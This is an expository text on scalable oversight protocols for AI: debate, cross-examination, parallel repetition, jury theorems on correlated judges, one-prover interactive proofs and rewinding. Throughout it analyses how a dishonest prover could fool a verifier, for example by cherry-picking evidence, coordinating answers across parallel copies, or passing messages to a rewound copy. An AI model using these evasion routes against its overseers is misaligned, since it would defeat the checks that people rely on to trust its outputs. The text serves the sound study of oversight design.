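On a noisy line the answers arrive unlabelled, so the verifier cannot tell which move continues which game. Following every combination would produce exponentially many games. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz instead have the verifier keep a table of positions and send the whole table at every turn. Each reply consists of a choice of column and a move for every position in it, and the resulting positions form a row of the next table. The table never has more rows or columns than there are replies in a round. Whenever it is the winning side's turn, some column contains only positions that this side can win, and the truthful prover picks that column and plays the winning moves. On the losing side's turn, the truthful prover makes no move. Whatever moves the forged replies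 contain, the next table again has a column of winning positions for the winning side, so the game ends with the right result.

The method decides every problem in PSPACE, and Irving and colleagues later matched the same class to debate between perfect players. The 1988 work also describes the judge in the same way, as someone with little time who hears two lawyers argue a case they know thoroughly. One of the lawyers wants the judge to get the facts right.

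Ordinary repetition can also fail when replies don't identify their senders. Suppose a liar passes a test half the time, so that twenty tests in a row would expose a single liar almost every time. If an adversary sends ten lying replies to each test, at least one passes in nearly every round, and the chance that this happens in all twenty rounds is 98 per cent. The verifier cannot tell whether one sender passed every test or different senders passed different ones. Similarly, a designer who collects anonymous answers from readers cannot tell which answers came from the same reader.

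The game is hard to apply to human judges. If only one methodologist in ten can spot the flaw in study 12, the verifier would like that reader to debate the other nine. But a debate about whether a flaw is "clear" ends in another judgement, not in a position that anyone can score, as a board game does. The method works only where the dispute can be reduced to something the verifier can check, or to a question that readers answer reliably.

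### Running the copies at the same time

Running a protocol 231 times in a row is slow, so a designer may want to send all the questions at once. This is harmless with human readers if each question goes to a different person, but it is riskier with provers. Under cross-examination, two copies of Alice try to get the same verdict and cannot talk to each other. Complexity theorists call this a two-prover game, and the game's value is the highest probability with which the provers can win.

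If the provers must win *n* games one after another, each with value *v*, their chance is at most *v*ⁿ. This bound need not hold when the *n* games are played in parallel. Raz points out in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games* that the verifier treats the copies independently but the provers need not, since each prover sees all of its questions before answering any.

Uriel Feige found a counterexample in 1991, which *Guess your neighbor's input* (Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues, 2025) analyses in detail. Two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a random bit. Each replies with 0, 1 or "pass". They win if exactly one of them passes and the other names the passing player's bit. Their best chance of winning is ½, which they can achieve by having Alice always pass and Bob always say 0.

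With two copies at once, independence would suggest ¼. The winning strategy, which *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) also describes, is a bet that Alice's first bit equals Bob's second:

1. In the first copy, Alice passes and Bob names his own second bit as his guess at her first.
2. In the second copy, Bob passes and Alice names her own first bit as her guess at his second.

Both guesses are right if the two bits match and both are wrong if they don't, so the players win both copies with probability 1/2, as often as they win one. Schmidt and colleagues give the value for three copies as 5/16, where independence would give 1/8. For any even number *n* of copies, they give it as (1/2)^(*n*/2). The players are therefore as likely to win fourteen parallel copies as seven consecutive runs.

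Raz's parallel repetition theorem rules out anything much worse for two provers. If a game's value is below 1, the chance of winning all *n* parallel copies falls exponentially in *n*. The rate depends on the value of the game and on the length of the provers' answers. Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, gives an explicit bound:

(1 − (1 − *v*)³/6000)^(*n*/log(|*A*||*B*|))

|*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of answers open to each prover. For Feige's game this formula guarantees an error of 1 per cent only after about 700,000 copies, although 14 are enough. Holenstein did not try to optimise the constant, but some dependence on answer length is unavoidable. Feige and Verbitsky, in *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition*, prove that no fixed number of parallel copies reduces the error from one constant to another in every game.

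For general games with three or more provers, mathematicians have proved only that the chance of winning every copy tends to zero, not that it falls exponentially. Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, prove an exponential decline for any number of provers when the verifier checks only the sum of their answers. For two provers, *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) identifies how much they can communicate after seeing their questions before the exponential decline disappears.

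These theorems concern winning every copy, but the debate verifier takes a majority, so a designer cannot simply use the theorems' rates in the calculation of 231 runs. Consecutive runs avoid this problem because the verifier finishes each run before it draws the questions for the next, so the copies of Alice never see two runs' questions together.

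## Saying what independence means

Every calculation about repetition multiplies probabilities. If two readers are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, they are both wrong 9 per cent of the time only if their errors are independent. In general, events *A* and *B* are independent given a fact *C* if

P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*)

The same two events can be independent given one fact and dependent given another, so a guarantee has to say what it holds fixed.

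### What to hold fixed

Three choices of *C* matter for the caffeine review:

- Answers are independent given the question if they are fresh answers to a fixed text.
- Judges' errors are independent given the truth if, among studies that really are flawed, one reader's missing the flaw does not change the chance that another misses it. The same must hold for false alarms about sound studies.
- Pieces of evidence are independent given the truth if their errors are unrelated, whether or not caffeine improves learning.

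Fresh answers need not be independent given the truth. Suppose that the text of a study is a good guide to its quality 90 per cent of the time, and that a reader then judges it correctly with probability 0.8. The other 10 per cent of the time the text is misleading, perhaps because it omits that the examiners knew who had taken caffeine, and a reader is right with probability only 0.2. The readers work separately, so their answers are independent given the text. Each is right 74 per cent of the time overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Two readers are both right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent if their errors were independent given the truth, because a text that misleads one tends to mislead the other.

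Judges can also make independent errors about dependent evidence, such as trials that share an exam. Suppose that caffeine does nothing and that a trial shows a benefit exactly when its exam is faulty, which happens one time in ten. Two trials that share an exam then both show a benefit one time in ten, instead of the one time in a hundred expected if they used separate exams with independent faults.

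### Independent in pairs but not together

Even when every pair of readers is independent, the whole group may not be. Suppose 101 readers judge study 12. With probability 100/101, exactly 30 of them, picked at random, are wrong. With probability 1/101 they all give the same answer, and that answer is wrong with probability 30/101. The chance that two particular readers are both wrong is

(100/101) × (30 × 29)/(101 × 100) + (1/101) × (30/101) = (30/101)²

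This is exactly the figure for two independent readers, so comparing pairs of readers would not reveal a problem. The majority is wrong only when every reader is wrong, which happens 0.29 per cent of the time. If all 101 readers were fully independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.001 per cent of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover this case, because it requires full independence. Chebyshev's inequality does. It bounds the chance that a sum *S* misses its expected value by *t* or more:

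P(|*S* − E[*S*]| ≥ *t*) ≤ Var(*S*)/*t*²

The variance of a sum depends only on the variances of its terms and the covariances between pairs of them, so Chebyshev's inequality needs only pairwise independence to bound the probability of a wrong majority. If each reader is right 70 per cent of the time, the bound is 5.25/*n* for *n* readers. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 per cent then takes 525 readers, compared with 58 under Hoeffding's inequality. The gap widens for stricter targets because Chebyshev's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while Hoeffding's shrinks exponentially. Keeping the total error over 99 questions to at most 1 per cent takes 51,975 readers per question with Chebyshev's inequality and 116 with Hoeffding's.

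### What correlated judges are worth

Most readers are not independent even in pairs. Let *q* be the chance that a reader is wrong, and let *r* be the correlation between any two readers' errors once the truth is fixed. Each reader's error has variance *q*(1 − *q*), and each pair has covariance *rq*(1 − *q*). Adding up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *n*², gives the variance of the share of readers who are wrong:

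*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With *m* independent readers the variance would be *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This *m* is the effective number of judges. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Correlation *r* | 5 readers are worth | 25 readers | 100 readers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
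| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between readers, which would be hard to notice in a small sample, a hundred readers give the verifier about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the last seventy-five add very little.

The limit assumes that every new reader is as correlated with the others as the existing readers are. Suppose instead that the hundred readers come from ten laboratories, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each laboratory and none between them. Each laboratory's readers are then worth about 1.8 independent readers, and the whole group is worth about 18. Adding readers from the same laboratories cannot raise that above 20, but adding a hundred readers from ten new laboratories with the same correlations would double it.

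The effective number describes how much the share of wrong answers varies, but it does not determine the chance of a wrong majority. The 101 readers in the earlier example have a correlation of zero, so their effective number is 101, yet their majority is wrong about 300 times as often as that of 101 fully independent readers.

### Many jurors, one body of evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. If every juror is right with the same probability above ½, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury, and that probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) accepts as reasonable the idea that larger groups do better, but rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible.

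Dietrich and List (2004) explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's theorem would suit jurors who each found their own clue at the crime scene, but real jurors all hear the same evidence in court. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, the hair misleads the whole jury. The votes are independent given the evidence but not given the defendant's guilt or innocence. Someone who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote "not guilty" will expect the eleventh to do the same.

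The readers of study 12 are in the same position. Each is wrong 26 per cent of the time, but the chance that the next reader is wrong rises to 38 per cent after one wrong answer and to 73 per cent after three wrong answers in a row.

Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. That probability is 90 per cent for study 12. The table compares a group whose readers each have separate evidence with a group whose readers all read the same text. In both groups, each reader is right 74 per cent of the time.

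| Readers | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| 11 | 95.9% | 89.1% |
| 25 | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 90% |

The effective number of judges gives a similar answer here. The correlation between two readers' errors is about 0.17, so any number of these readers is worth at most about six independent ones. The majority of five independent readers with the same accuracy is right 88.6 per cent of the time and the majority of seven 92 per cent, so the 90 per cent limit falls between them.

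Adding readers does remove individual mistakes of interpretation. As the number of readers grows, the majority almost certainly reaches what Dietrich and List call the ideal interpretation, the conclusion the best possible reader would draw from the same text. The exponential bounds on repetition therefore still hold for what good readers would conclude from the text, but not for whether the study is sound.

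The same limit applies to a court's confidence. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and the evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time in either case, even a unanimous verdict justifies at most 90 per cent confidence. A court that requires 95 per cent confidence could not convict on this evidence, and Dietrich and List point out that a jury of ten million would make no difference.

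Adding readers can even make the verdict worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, divide problems into easy ones, where each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and hard ones, where each is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of studies are easy and readers are right about them 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are hard and readers are right about them 40 per cent of the time. A single reader is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority of a very large group is right only 60 per cent of the time, because it is almost certainly wrong on hard studies, where each reader is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. With 31 readers, the majority is wrong about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if the readers were independent and each 70 per cent accurate.

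### Nine bodies of evidence

Drawing new evidence removes the limit that new readers leave in place. Suppose the verifier can obtain nine separate pieces of evidence about a claim, each misleading with probability 0.1 independently of the others, and gives each one to its own large panel. Each panel is right about 90 per cent of the time, and the panels' errors are independent given the truth. The majority of panels is wrong only if at least five pieces mislead. Writing C(9, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* pieces from nine, the chance of this is

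Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.1*ᵏ* × 0.9⁹⁻*ᵏ*, for *k* from 5 to 9

This comes to 0.0009, or about 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one piece of evidence and any number of readers.

The same reasoning shows how to spend a fixed amount of reading time. With 25 readings, the verifier could:

- give one piece of evidence to 25 readers, for an error of 10 per cent;
- give each of five pieces to five readers and take the majority of the five panels, for an error of 2.5 per cent;
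- give each of 25 pieces to one reader, for an error of 0.5 per cent.

If new evidence costs no more than a new reading, the verifier should never pay for a second opinion on the same piece.

All these figures hold only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Their results look independent, but something unusual in the patient's body could make every test fail. For study 12, the raw scores, the exam paper and the examiners' notes may look like three sources, but they may share an error if the lead author edited all of them.

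Independence is harder to judge when an AI system supplies the evidence, as it often does in a debate or a similar procedure. UK AISI warns that people may become overconfident when an AI system offers many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from the same source. Its list of open problems includes which formulation of independence a soundness proof needs. The guarantees of some published protocols already require independent support.

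A dishonest prover can also spoil independent evidence by choosing which pieces to show. Suppose there are 45 separate pieces, each with a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, and Alice picks the nine that the panels see. She needs five misleading pieces, and the chance that the 45 include at least five is 47 per cent. Her choice raises the error from 0.1 per cent to 47 per cent, although no piece influenced any other and no panel made a mistake. The verifier therefore has to draw the nine pieces itself, or the guarantee has to allow for Alice's choice.

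### Common causes

Keeping readers in separate rooms prevents one answer from influencing another, but it does not make the answers independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann use a standard causal principle that events which do not affect one another are independent once all their common causes are fixed. For example, jurors may all be more lenient on sunny days. Even if the defendant is known to be innocent, one vote to acquit is then evidence of sunshine, and so raises the probability that the next juror will vote to acquit.

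A designer can use this principle to find out which kind of independence to expect. If readers don't influence one another, then:

- their answers are independent without fixing anything if they have no common cause at all, which would be a bad sign in competent readers, because the quality of the study ought to influence all of them;
- their answers are independent given the truth if the truth is their only common cause;
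- their answers are independent given the common causes in every case.

For a jury theorem, Dietrich and Spiekermann hold fixed both the common causes and the truth, which they together call the problem. The problem must include the truth because a theorem about correct majorities needs independent errors, not just independent answers.

Fixing the truth can itself create dependence. In one of their examples, two agents each watch a different suspect, and the suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. The agents' reports are independent at first. But suppose there was no meeting, and the first agent reported that his suspect left. The other suspect must then have stayed at home, so the second agent's report becomes predictable. A conclusion that requires both study 12 and study 60 to be sound has the same structure. If the conclusion is known to be false, a favourable verdict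 on study 12 makes an unfavourable one on study 60 more likely. For compound claims like this, the designer should fix the truth about each study, not just about the conclusion.

Judges who answer independently can also make dependent errors when their answers define the truth. Suppose a flaw counts as "clear" if and only if two particular methodologists both say so, and each independently says yes half the time. Each agrees with the final ruling ¾ of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right 9/16 of the time, but they are both right only half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury theorem excludes such cases by requiring a truth that does not depend on the votes.

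The choice of what to hold fixed involves what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a tension between independence and competence. If we hold the text of study 12 fixed, the readers' answers are independent, but each reader is wrong 80 per cent of the time when the text misleads. If we hold only the truth fixed, each reader is right 74 per cent of the time, but their errors are correlated. Condorcet's theorem requires independence and competence with the same things held fixed, and no choice in this example gives both.

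The trade-off also affects whether readers should talk to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion gives people more shared sources, which makes their votes more alike, but it usually makes each person more accurate. If the readers discuss a study and then vote in secret, their votes can still be independent given everything they heard. The verifier then has more accurate readers, but no evidence beyond what they pooled.

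### When varied evidence confirms less

Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, which builds on ideas from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, treats two pieces of evidence for a claim as independent if learning one does not change how much support the other gives. The likelihood ratio measures this support. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the two pieces are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, their ratios multiply. For example, a verdict from a panel that is right 90 per cent of the time has a ratio of 9, so matching verdicts from two such independent panels have a combined ratio of 81 and raise an even chance to 98.8 per cent.

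In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier examine the claim that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. This claim has exceptions. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found that a hypothesis can receive more support from one unreliable instrument than from several independent ones. The model in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) treats an instrument as either perfectly reliable or no better than a randomiser.

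The same model can describe readers. Suppose each reader has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable reader has a 10 per cent chance of saying "flawed" each time they are asked, whatever the study is like. Study 12 is initially as likely to be flawed as sound. One "flawed" verdict raises the probability of a flaw to 78 per cent. A second from a different reader raises it to 92 per cent, but a second from the same reader raises it to 96 per cent. An unreliable reader would rarely say "flawed" twice, so the repeated verdict is good evidence that this reader is reliable.

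Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as randomisers and models them as systematically biased. Suppose an unreliable reader either always says "flawed", which has probability 0.1, or never says it. A second "flawed" verdict from the same reader then leaves the probability of a flaw at 78 per cent, while a second one from a different reader raises it to 92 per cent. Modelling unreliable sources this way restores the advantage of variety when sources are either fully dependent or fully independent.

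Real sources often fall between those extremes. Claveau mentions two groups of physicists who tested whether neutrinos travel faster than light. They used different detectors but the same beam of particles, so their possible errors overlapped only partly. When Claveau allowed for such degrees of independence, exceptions returned, but only when sources were at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable.

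Claveau and Grenier found exceptions even when sources are probably reliable. They distinguish independent sources from reports about different consequences of a hypothesis. Suppose grades in any particular course rise with probability 0.4 if caffeine helps learning and 0.1 if it does not. One laboratory measures the grades. It has an 80 per cent chance of being reliable, a 10 per cent chance of always reporting a rise and a 10 per cent chance of never reporting one. If the odds that caffeine helps are even at first, a reported rise in chemistry grades increases the probability to 70 per cent. If the same laboratory then reports a rise in history grades, the probability falls to 68 per cent. Two such rises would be unusual even if caffeine worked, so the chance that the laboratory always reports a rise goes from 33 to 60 per cent after the second report.

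*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable source gives no information in either model, whether it guesses or is biased. Many human readers are partly reliable, since a careless methodologist still notices some flaws. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". A designer who wants to give extra credit for variety has to specify how a bad source behaves, because the same two reports can raise or lower confidence depending on whether the source guesses or always says yes.

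## Choosing between one prover and two

A single prover is simpler to run than two because nobody has to train an opponent. If every step of the caffeine review were a computer program, one prover would also be enough for any problem in PSPACE, even if that prover were dishonest. This follows from Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with a one-prover interactive proof.

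### How one prover convinces a verifier

The standard PSPACE problem is a formula such as "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* such that ...", where each variable is 0 or 1. With 100 variables, nobody can try every combination. The proof works by turning the formula into a polynomial:

1. Logic becomes arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). "For every *x*" multiplies the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and "there is an *x*" combines them by the rule for "or".
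2. The arithmetic moves to a finite field, for example the remainders after division by 101. Variables can now take values such as 37, which mean nothing in the original formula.
3. Taking one variable at a time, Alice states the polynomial that remains once all the later variables have been dealt with. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 combine to give what she claimed before, then picks a random number from the field. Alice has to defend her polynomial's value at that number.
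4. When no variables are left, the verifier works out the formula itself at the random numbers it has picked.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that for every *x* there is a *y* such that *x* and *y* are both 1. The claim fails at *x* = 0. The formula is *xy*, and combining its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 gives the polynomial *x*. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 multiply to 0, but Alice needs 1, so she states the constant polynomial 1 instead. The verifier picks *x* = 37, where the true value is 37 but Alice is now committed to 1. For the next variable, the true polynomial is 37*y*, which would fail the verifier's check, so she states *y*, which passes. The verifier picks *y* = 5. Alice's polynomial gives 5, but the true value is 37 × 5, which is 84 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects.

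Alice's cheating goes undetected only if a random number is a point where her false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* points. Here *d* is 1 and there are two rounds, so her chance is at most 2 in 101. The verifier can make this chance as small as it likes by using a larger field. Longer formulas need an extra step to keep the degree low.

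### Asking a person about 37

Now suppose that evaluating the formula requires a methodologist's opinion, and that *x* is 1 if the examiners knew who had taken caffeine and 0 if they did not. After the first three steps, the verifier needs the methodologist's answer at *x* = 37. A methodologist can judge a study with *x* = 0 or *x* = 1, but no study has *x* = 37. Making the methodologist answer anyway would not help, because the random check works only if the answers fit a single low-degree polynomial.

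No one-prover method can avoid the problem for every oracle. Complexity theorists test this with a random oracle, whose answers are set by coin tosses and then stay fixed. With probability 1 over those tosses, some problems in PSPACE relative to the oracle have no one-prover proof, so IP = PSPACE does not relativise.

This is why the UK AI Security Institute uses the rule of thumb that only results that relativise matter for AI safety. The institute doesn't define exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and it accepts that someone may yet find a useful exception, which would be welcome because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule covers messy work that people have to judge, not work that a program can check. Relativising is also only a necessary condition. A protocol can relativise and still fail because the provers don't know the answers their argument depends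 on, as with Alice's claim about the product of two secret primes.

A random oracle is also a pessimistic model of a person, because human answers have a lot of structure. For example, a methodologist who objects to one unblinded study will usually object to the next. A protocol that exploited such structure could succeed even though the theorem rules out a general method, but its guarantee would depend on people's answers actually having that structure.

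### Adding an opponent

A second prover restores PSPACE without any algebra. Take the claim that there is an exclusion rule for which a methodologist would find no clear flaw in any study that passes. Alice chooses a rule, Bob chooses a study that passes it, and the verifier asks a methodologist whether that study has a clear flaw. If the claim is true, Alice has a rule that wins whatever Bob picks; otherwise, Bob can answer any rule with a study that passes it but has a clear flaw.

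A longer formula gives a longer game. Alice picks the value of each "there is" variable and Bob picks the value of each "for every" variable. At the end every variable is 0 or 1, so the verifier only asks people questions that make sense. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE mostly restates the definition of PSPACE as a game, and the same proof works when the formula includes oracle queries. The proof assumes that both sides play perfectly and want to beat each other. Debate needs more careful protocols to work for provers with limited time.

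Cross-examination goes further, to NEXP, because it can handle objects too large for anyone to write out. Suppose Alice claims she can divide an enormous collection of studies into two groups so that certain pairs are separated. Studies 12, 47 and 60 must all be in different groups, which is impossible with only two. In an ordinary debate, Bob can challenge any pair, say 12 and 47, and Alice puts one in each group. If he had challenged 47 and 60 instead, she would have separated those, because she never has to settle on one division.

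If the verifier instead asks three isolated copies of Alice about one study each, two of them must name the same group. No copy knows which pair Bob has in mind, so none can adjust its answer to fit that pair. The copies' answers behave like entries in a huge table that Alice fixed in advance. Bob can search the table for a contradiction, and the verifier reads only the few entries he points to. This works only if the copies share no memory and cannot see the transcript.

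The table shows what a polynomial-time verifier needs to reach each class. RE, the largest of these classes, contains the problems for which a computer can confirm every "yes" answer if it runs for long enough.

| Class | Fully specified computation | Computation with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| NP | One prover, one message | The same |
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers with cross-examination |
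| RE | Two cooperating provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

The last row is only of theoretical interest, since no real computer has unlimited memory. Below the first row, the verifier is safe even if all the provers in the middle column are dishonest. The provers in the right-hand column have to compete, and one of them has to argue for the truth. A designer who includes human judgments in the computation can't use algebraic methods and relies on competition between provers instead.

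### What one prover cannot do

Complexity classes describe which problems a verifier can handle at all, but a designer who pays for readings also wants the verifier to ask far fewer questions than the full check would. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (ROM means random oracle model), prove that no one-prover protocol can achieve this in general. For every time limit *t*, there is a *t*-step computation with a random oracle that no one-prover protocol can verify if its verifier asks only a vanishing share of *t* questions. Adding rounds of conversation doesn't help, and neither does requiring soundness only against cheating provers with limited computing power.

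We can illustrate the idea of the proof with the caffeine review if we change the review's rule. Suppose the verdicts on the 99 studies are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and Alice claims that an even number of the studies are flawed. If the claim is true, an honest Alice convinces the verifier at least two thirds of the time. If it is false, a dishonest Alice picks one study at random, pretends that its verdict is the opposite, and argues exactly as an honest Alice would if it were. The verifier can detect this only by asking about that study.

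If the verifier asks about *q* studies, the altered one is among them with probability at most *q*/99. To lower its probability of accepting the false claim from two thirds to one third, the verifier has to ask about at least 33 studies. With 99,000 studies, it would have to ask about 33,000.

Bob can predict every verdict himself, so he would end this deception with one question by pointing to the verdict that Alice changed. A second prover's role is to find such isolated lies for the verifier.

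Barbara and colleagues prove a companion result for claims that a hidden object exists, such as a long certificate that passes *t* tests. For these claims, the prover's messages cannot be much shorter than the certificate, even if the verifier may ask many more than *t* questions.

### When a few answers do not matter

The even-or-odd rule is the worst case because changing any one answer changes the output. Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. Under this definition, later questions that depend on earlier answers are recomputed after each change.

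Suppose only 33 of the 99 studies really are sound and support the conclusion. Alice needs 50, so she has to lie about at least 17. The correct verdict survives any 16 changes, which makes ε equal to 16/99, or about 0.16. If Alice has to fix her answers before the verifier picks a random sample, then *n* checks all miss her lies with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that below δ, the verifier needs about

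*n* = ln(1/δ)/ε

checks. At ε = 0.16 and δ = 1 per cent this is 29 readings. At ε = 0.05 it is 93, hardly fewer than reading everything. The review itself can do better than the general formula, because only false marks in favour of the conclusion help Alice. If she has marked 66 studies, 14 readings chosen at random from those 66 are enough.

For 99 studies the verifier can read Alice's list of marks and count them. The protocols of Chen and colleagues are for computations so long that the verifier cannot read even the list:

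1. Alice works out every question that the computation asks and every answer. With this list in place of the readers, the computation is fully specified, so the algebraic methods work again.
2. She and the verifier run an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier looks at only a few entries. Such a proof has a weak guarantee: it catches Alice only if the true list differs in many places from every list that would lead to her conclusion. Robustness ensures that it does whenever the conclusion is false.
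3. The verifier has no trustworthy copy of the true list, so it asks Alice for the entries it wants and puts those questions to real readers. It also makes her prove, by an ordinary one-prover proof, that these are the questions the computation would have asked.

The third step needs more care when one answer determines the next question, as when a statistician sees only the studies that a first reader keeps. Several versions of the first reader's answers may be close to the truth, and Alice could pick whichever version suits the questions that come up. To prevent this, she has to send a checksum, which is a summary, of each stage's list of answers at the start. The protocol uses checksums that always differ between two different lists that are both close to the true one. The proofs then run backwards from the last stage to the first, and each one also confirms the checksums.

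The number of questions to readers is on the order of 1/ε without such dependence, and roughly *d*/ε when there are *d* stages. A cryptographic version reduces this to the order of 1/ε for any number of stages. Alice sends a short fingerprint of the whole list, and the verifier opens 2/ε random entries. However, the guarantee no longer holds against a prover powerful enough to break the fingerprint.

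### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which is possible only because the prover is a program. The verifier saves Alice's state once she has worked out her list. It asks for one entry, restores her to the saved state, and asks for the next. She cannot fit an answer to the other questions because she does not know about them. This isolates her answers as cross-examination does, but with a single prover and no opponent. The method needs on the order of 1/ε questions to the oracle and no cryptography.

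Guan and colleagues tried it with an image classifier as the oracle. The computation showed the classifier many random sets of six pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit and took a majority vote. As the number of votes grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, with an error below one in a trillion. The number of queries stays level because the share of votes that would have to be false hardly changes as the number of votes grows. Running time improved less, and the verifier became faster than running the whole computation only at about seven million votes. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the computation.

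Isolation fails if Alice can store anything the verifier does not rewind. A language model that can write to a file or send a message could pass information to its restored copy, so the designer has to cut off every such channel.

The classifier also differs from a methodologist in that it always gives the same answer to the same question. All these one-prover protocols treat the oracle as a fixed function and reject at the first mismatch. Suppose Alice correctly predicts the majority view of each study, and each reader shares that view 90 per cent of the time. With one reader for each of 14 studies, an honest Alice passes only 23 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of nine fresh readers per study reduces the risk of wrongly rejecting her to about 1 per cent, but requires 126 readings. Using nine readers per study for all 99 studies would require 891.

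### Where robustness comes from

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a handful of their answers isn't worth much. They also suggest creating robustness through redundancy, by rewording questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking several people guards against readers' mistakes, but it does little against a prover who chooses where to lie. Suppose exactly 49 of the 99 studies count, so that one false mark changes the verdict. Alice has to falsify one answer in 99. If five people read each study and all agree, she has to falsify three answers in 495. That is a smaller share, so a random check is less likely to find a false answer. Chen and colleagues list among their open questions how to turn the intuition about redundancy into a theorem.

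Another difficulty is that robustness depends on the true verdicts, which the verifier doesn't know. For a majority rule, the verifier can get around this by requiring a margin. If it considers only reviews with at least 66 marks, every false conclusion it considers contains at least 17 false marks. True conclusions that rest on 50 to 65 studies then fail, so the designer gains soundness but loses some completeness. For more complicated conclusions, measures such as fractional block sensitivity replace the margin.

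### Two other ways to manage with one prover

When the oracle itself is a low-degree polynomial, Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one query, whether or not the computation is robust. Alice commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions and the other all the answers, and proves that the computation accepts with those answers. The verifier picks a random point in the field and asks the oracle whether the two polynomials match there. If even one answer is false, they almost certainly won't match.

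Although a single query would suit expensive readers, it is at a field point, so it meets the same obstacle as the IP = PSPACE protocol. A methodologist cannot answer such a query, but a database can, because a table of zeros and ones has a standard extension to the whole field. Someone trustworthy must still compute the extended value, which depends on the entire table.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, change the oracle differently, by having it sign its answers. If each methodologist digitally signs each verdict, Alice cannot invent verdicts, and the verifier can check a proof about them without asking anyone. This works for every computation, robust or not, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The verifier must trust the signers. The method saves the verifier's time but not the methodologists', since Alice needs 99 genuine signed verdicts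 before she can start. It is therefore most useful when signed verdicts already exist, for instance because a journal's referees signed theirs. It also lets Alice keep the studies confidential, which Chiesa and colleagues prove is impossible in general without signatures, even in a debate.

### An honest opponent or a safe margin

Debate requires an honest, equally able opponent, and Chen and colleagues doubt that one will be available. Their own protocols don't require such an opponent, but they do require the conclusion to be robust. A designer who doubts either assumption should examine the other just as closely.

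The two assumptions fail in different circumstances. The table shows the chance of exposing a false conclusion in the caffeine review if readers judge every study correctly. The weak Bob points to a false mark half the time and a correct one the other half, perhaps because he shares Alice's blind spots.

| What the verifier reads | 66 marks, 17 of them false | 50 marks, one of them false |
|---|---|---|
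| Ten marked studies at random | 96% | 20% |
| One study chosen by a perfect Bob | 100% | 100% |
| One study chosen by the weak Bob | 50% | 50% |
| One chosen by the weak Bob and nine at random | 97% | 59% |

Random checks work better than a mediocre opponent when the margin is wide, but even a mediocre opponent works better when the result depends on a single study. The last row combines both methods and uses ten readings in total. If Bob turns out to be useless or is colluding with Alice, only one of those readings is wasted.

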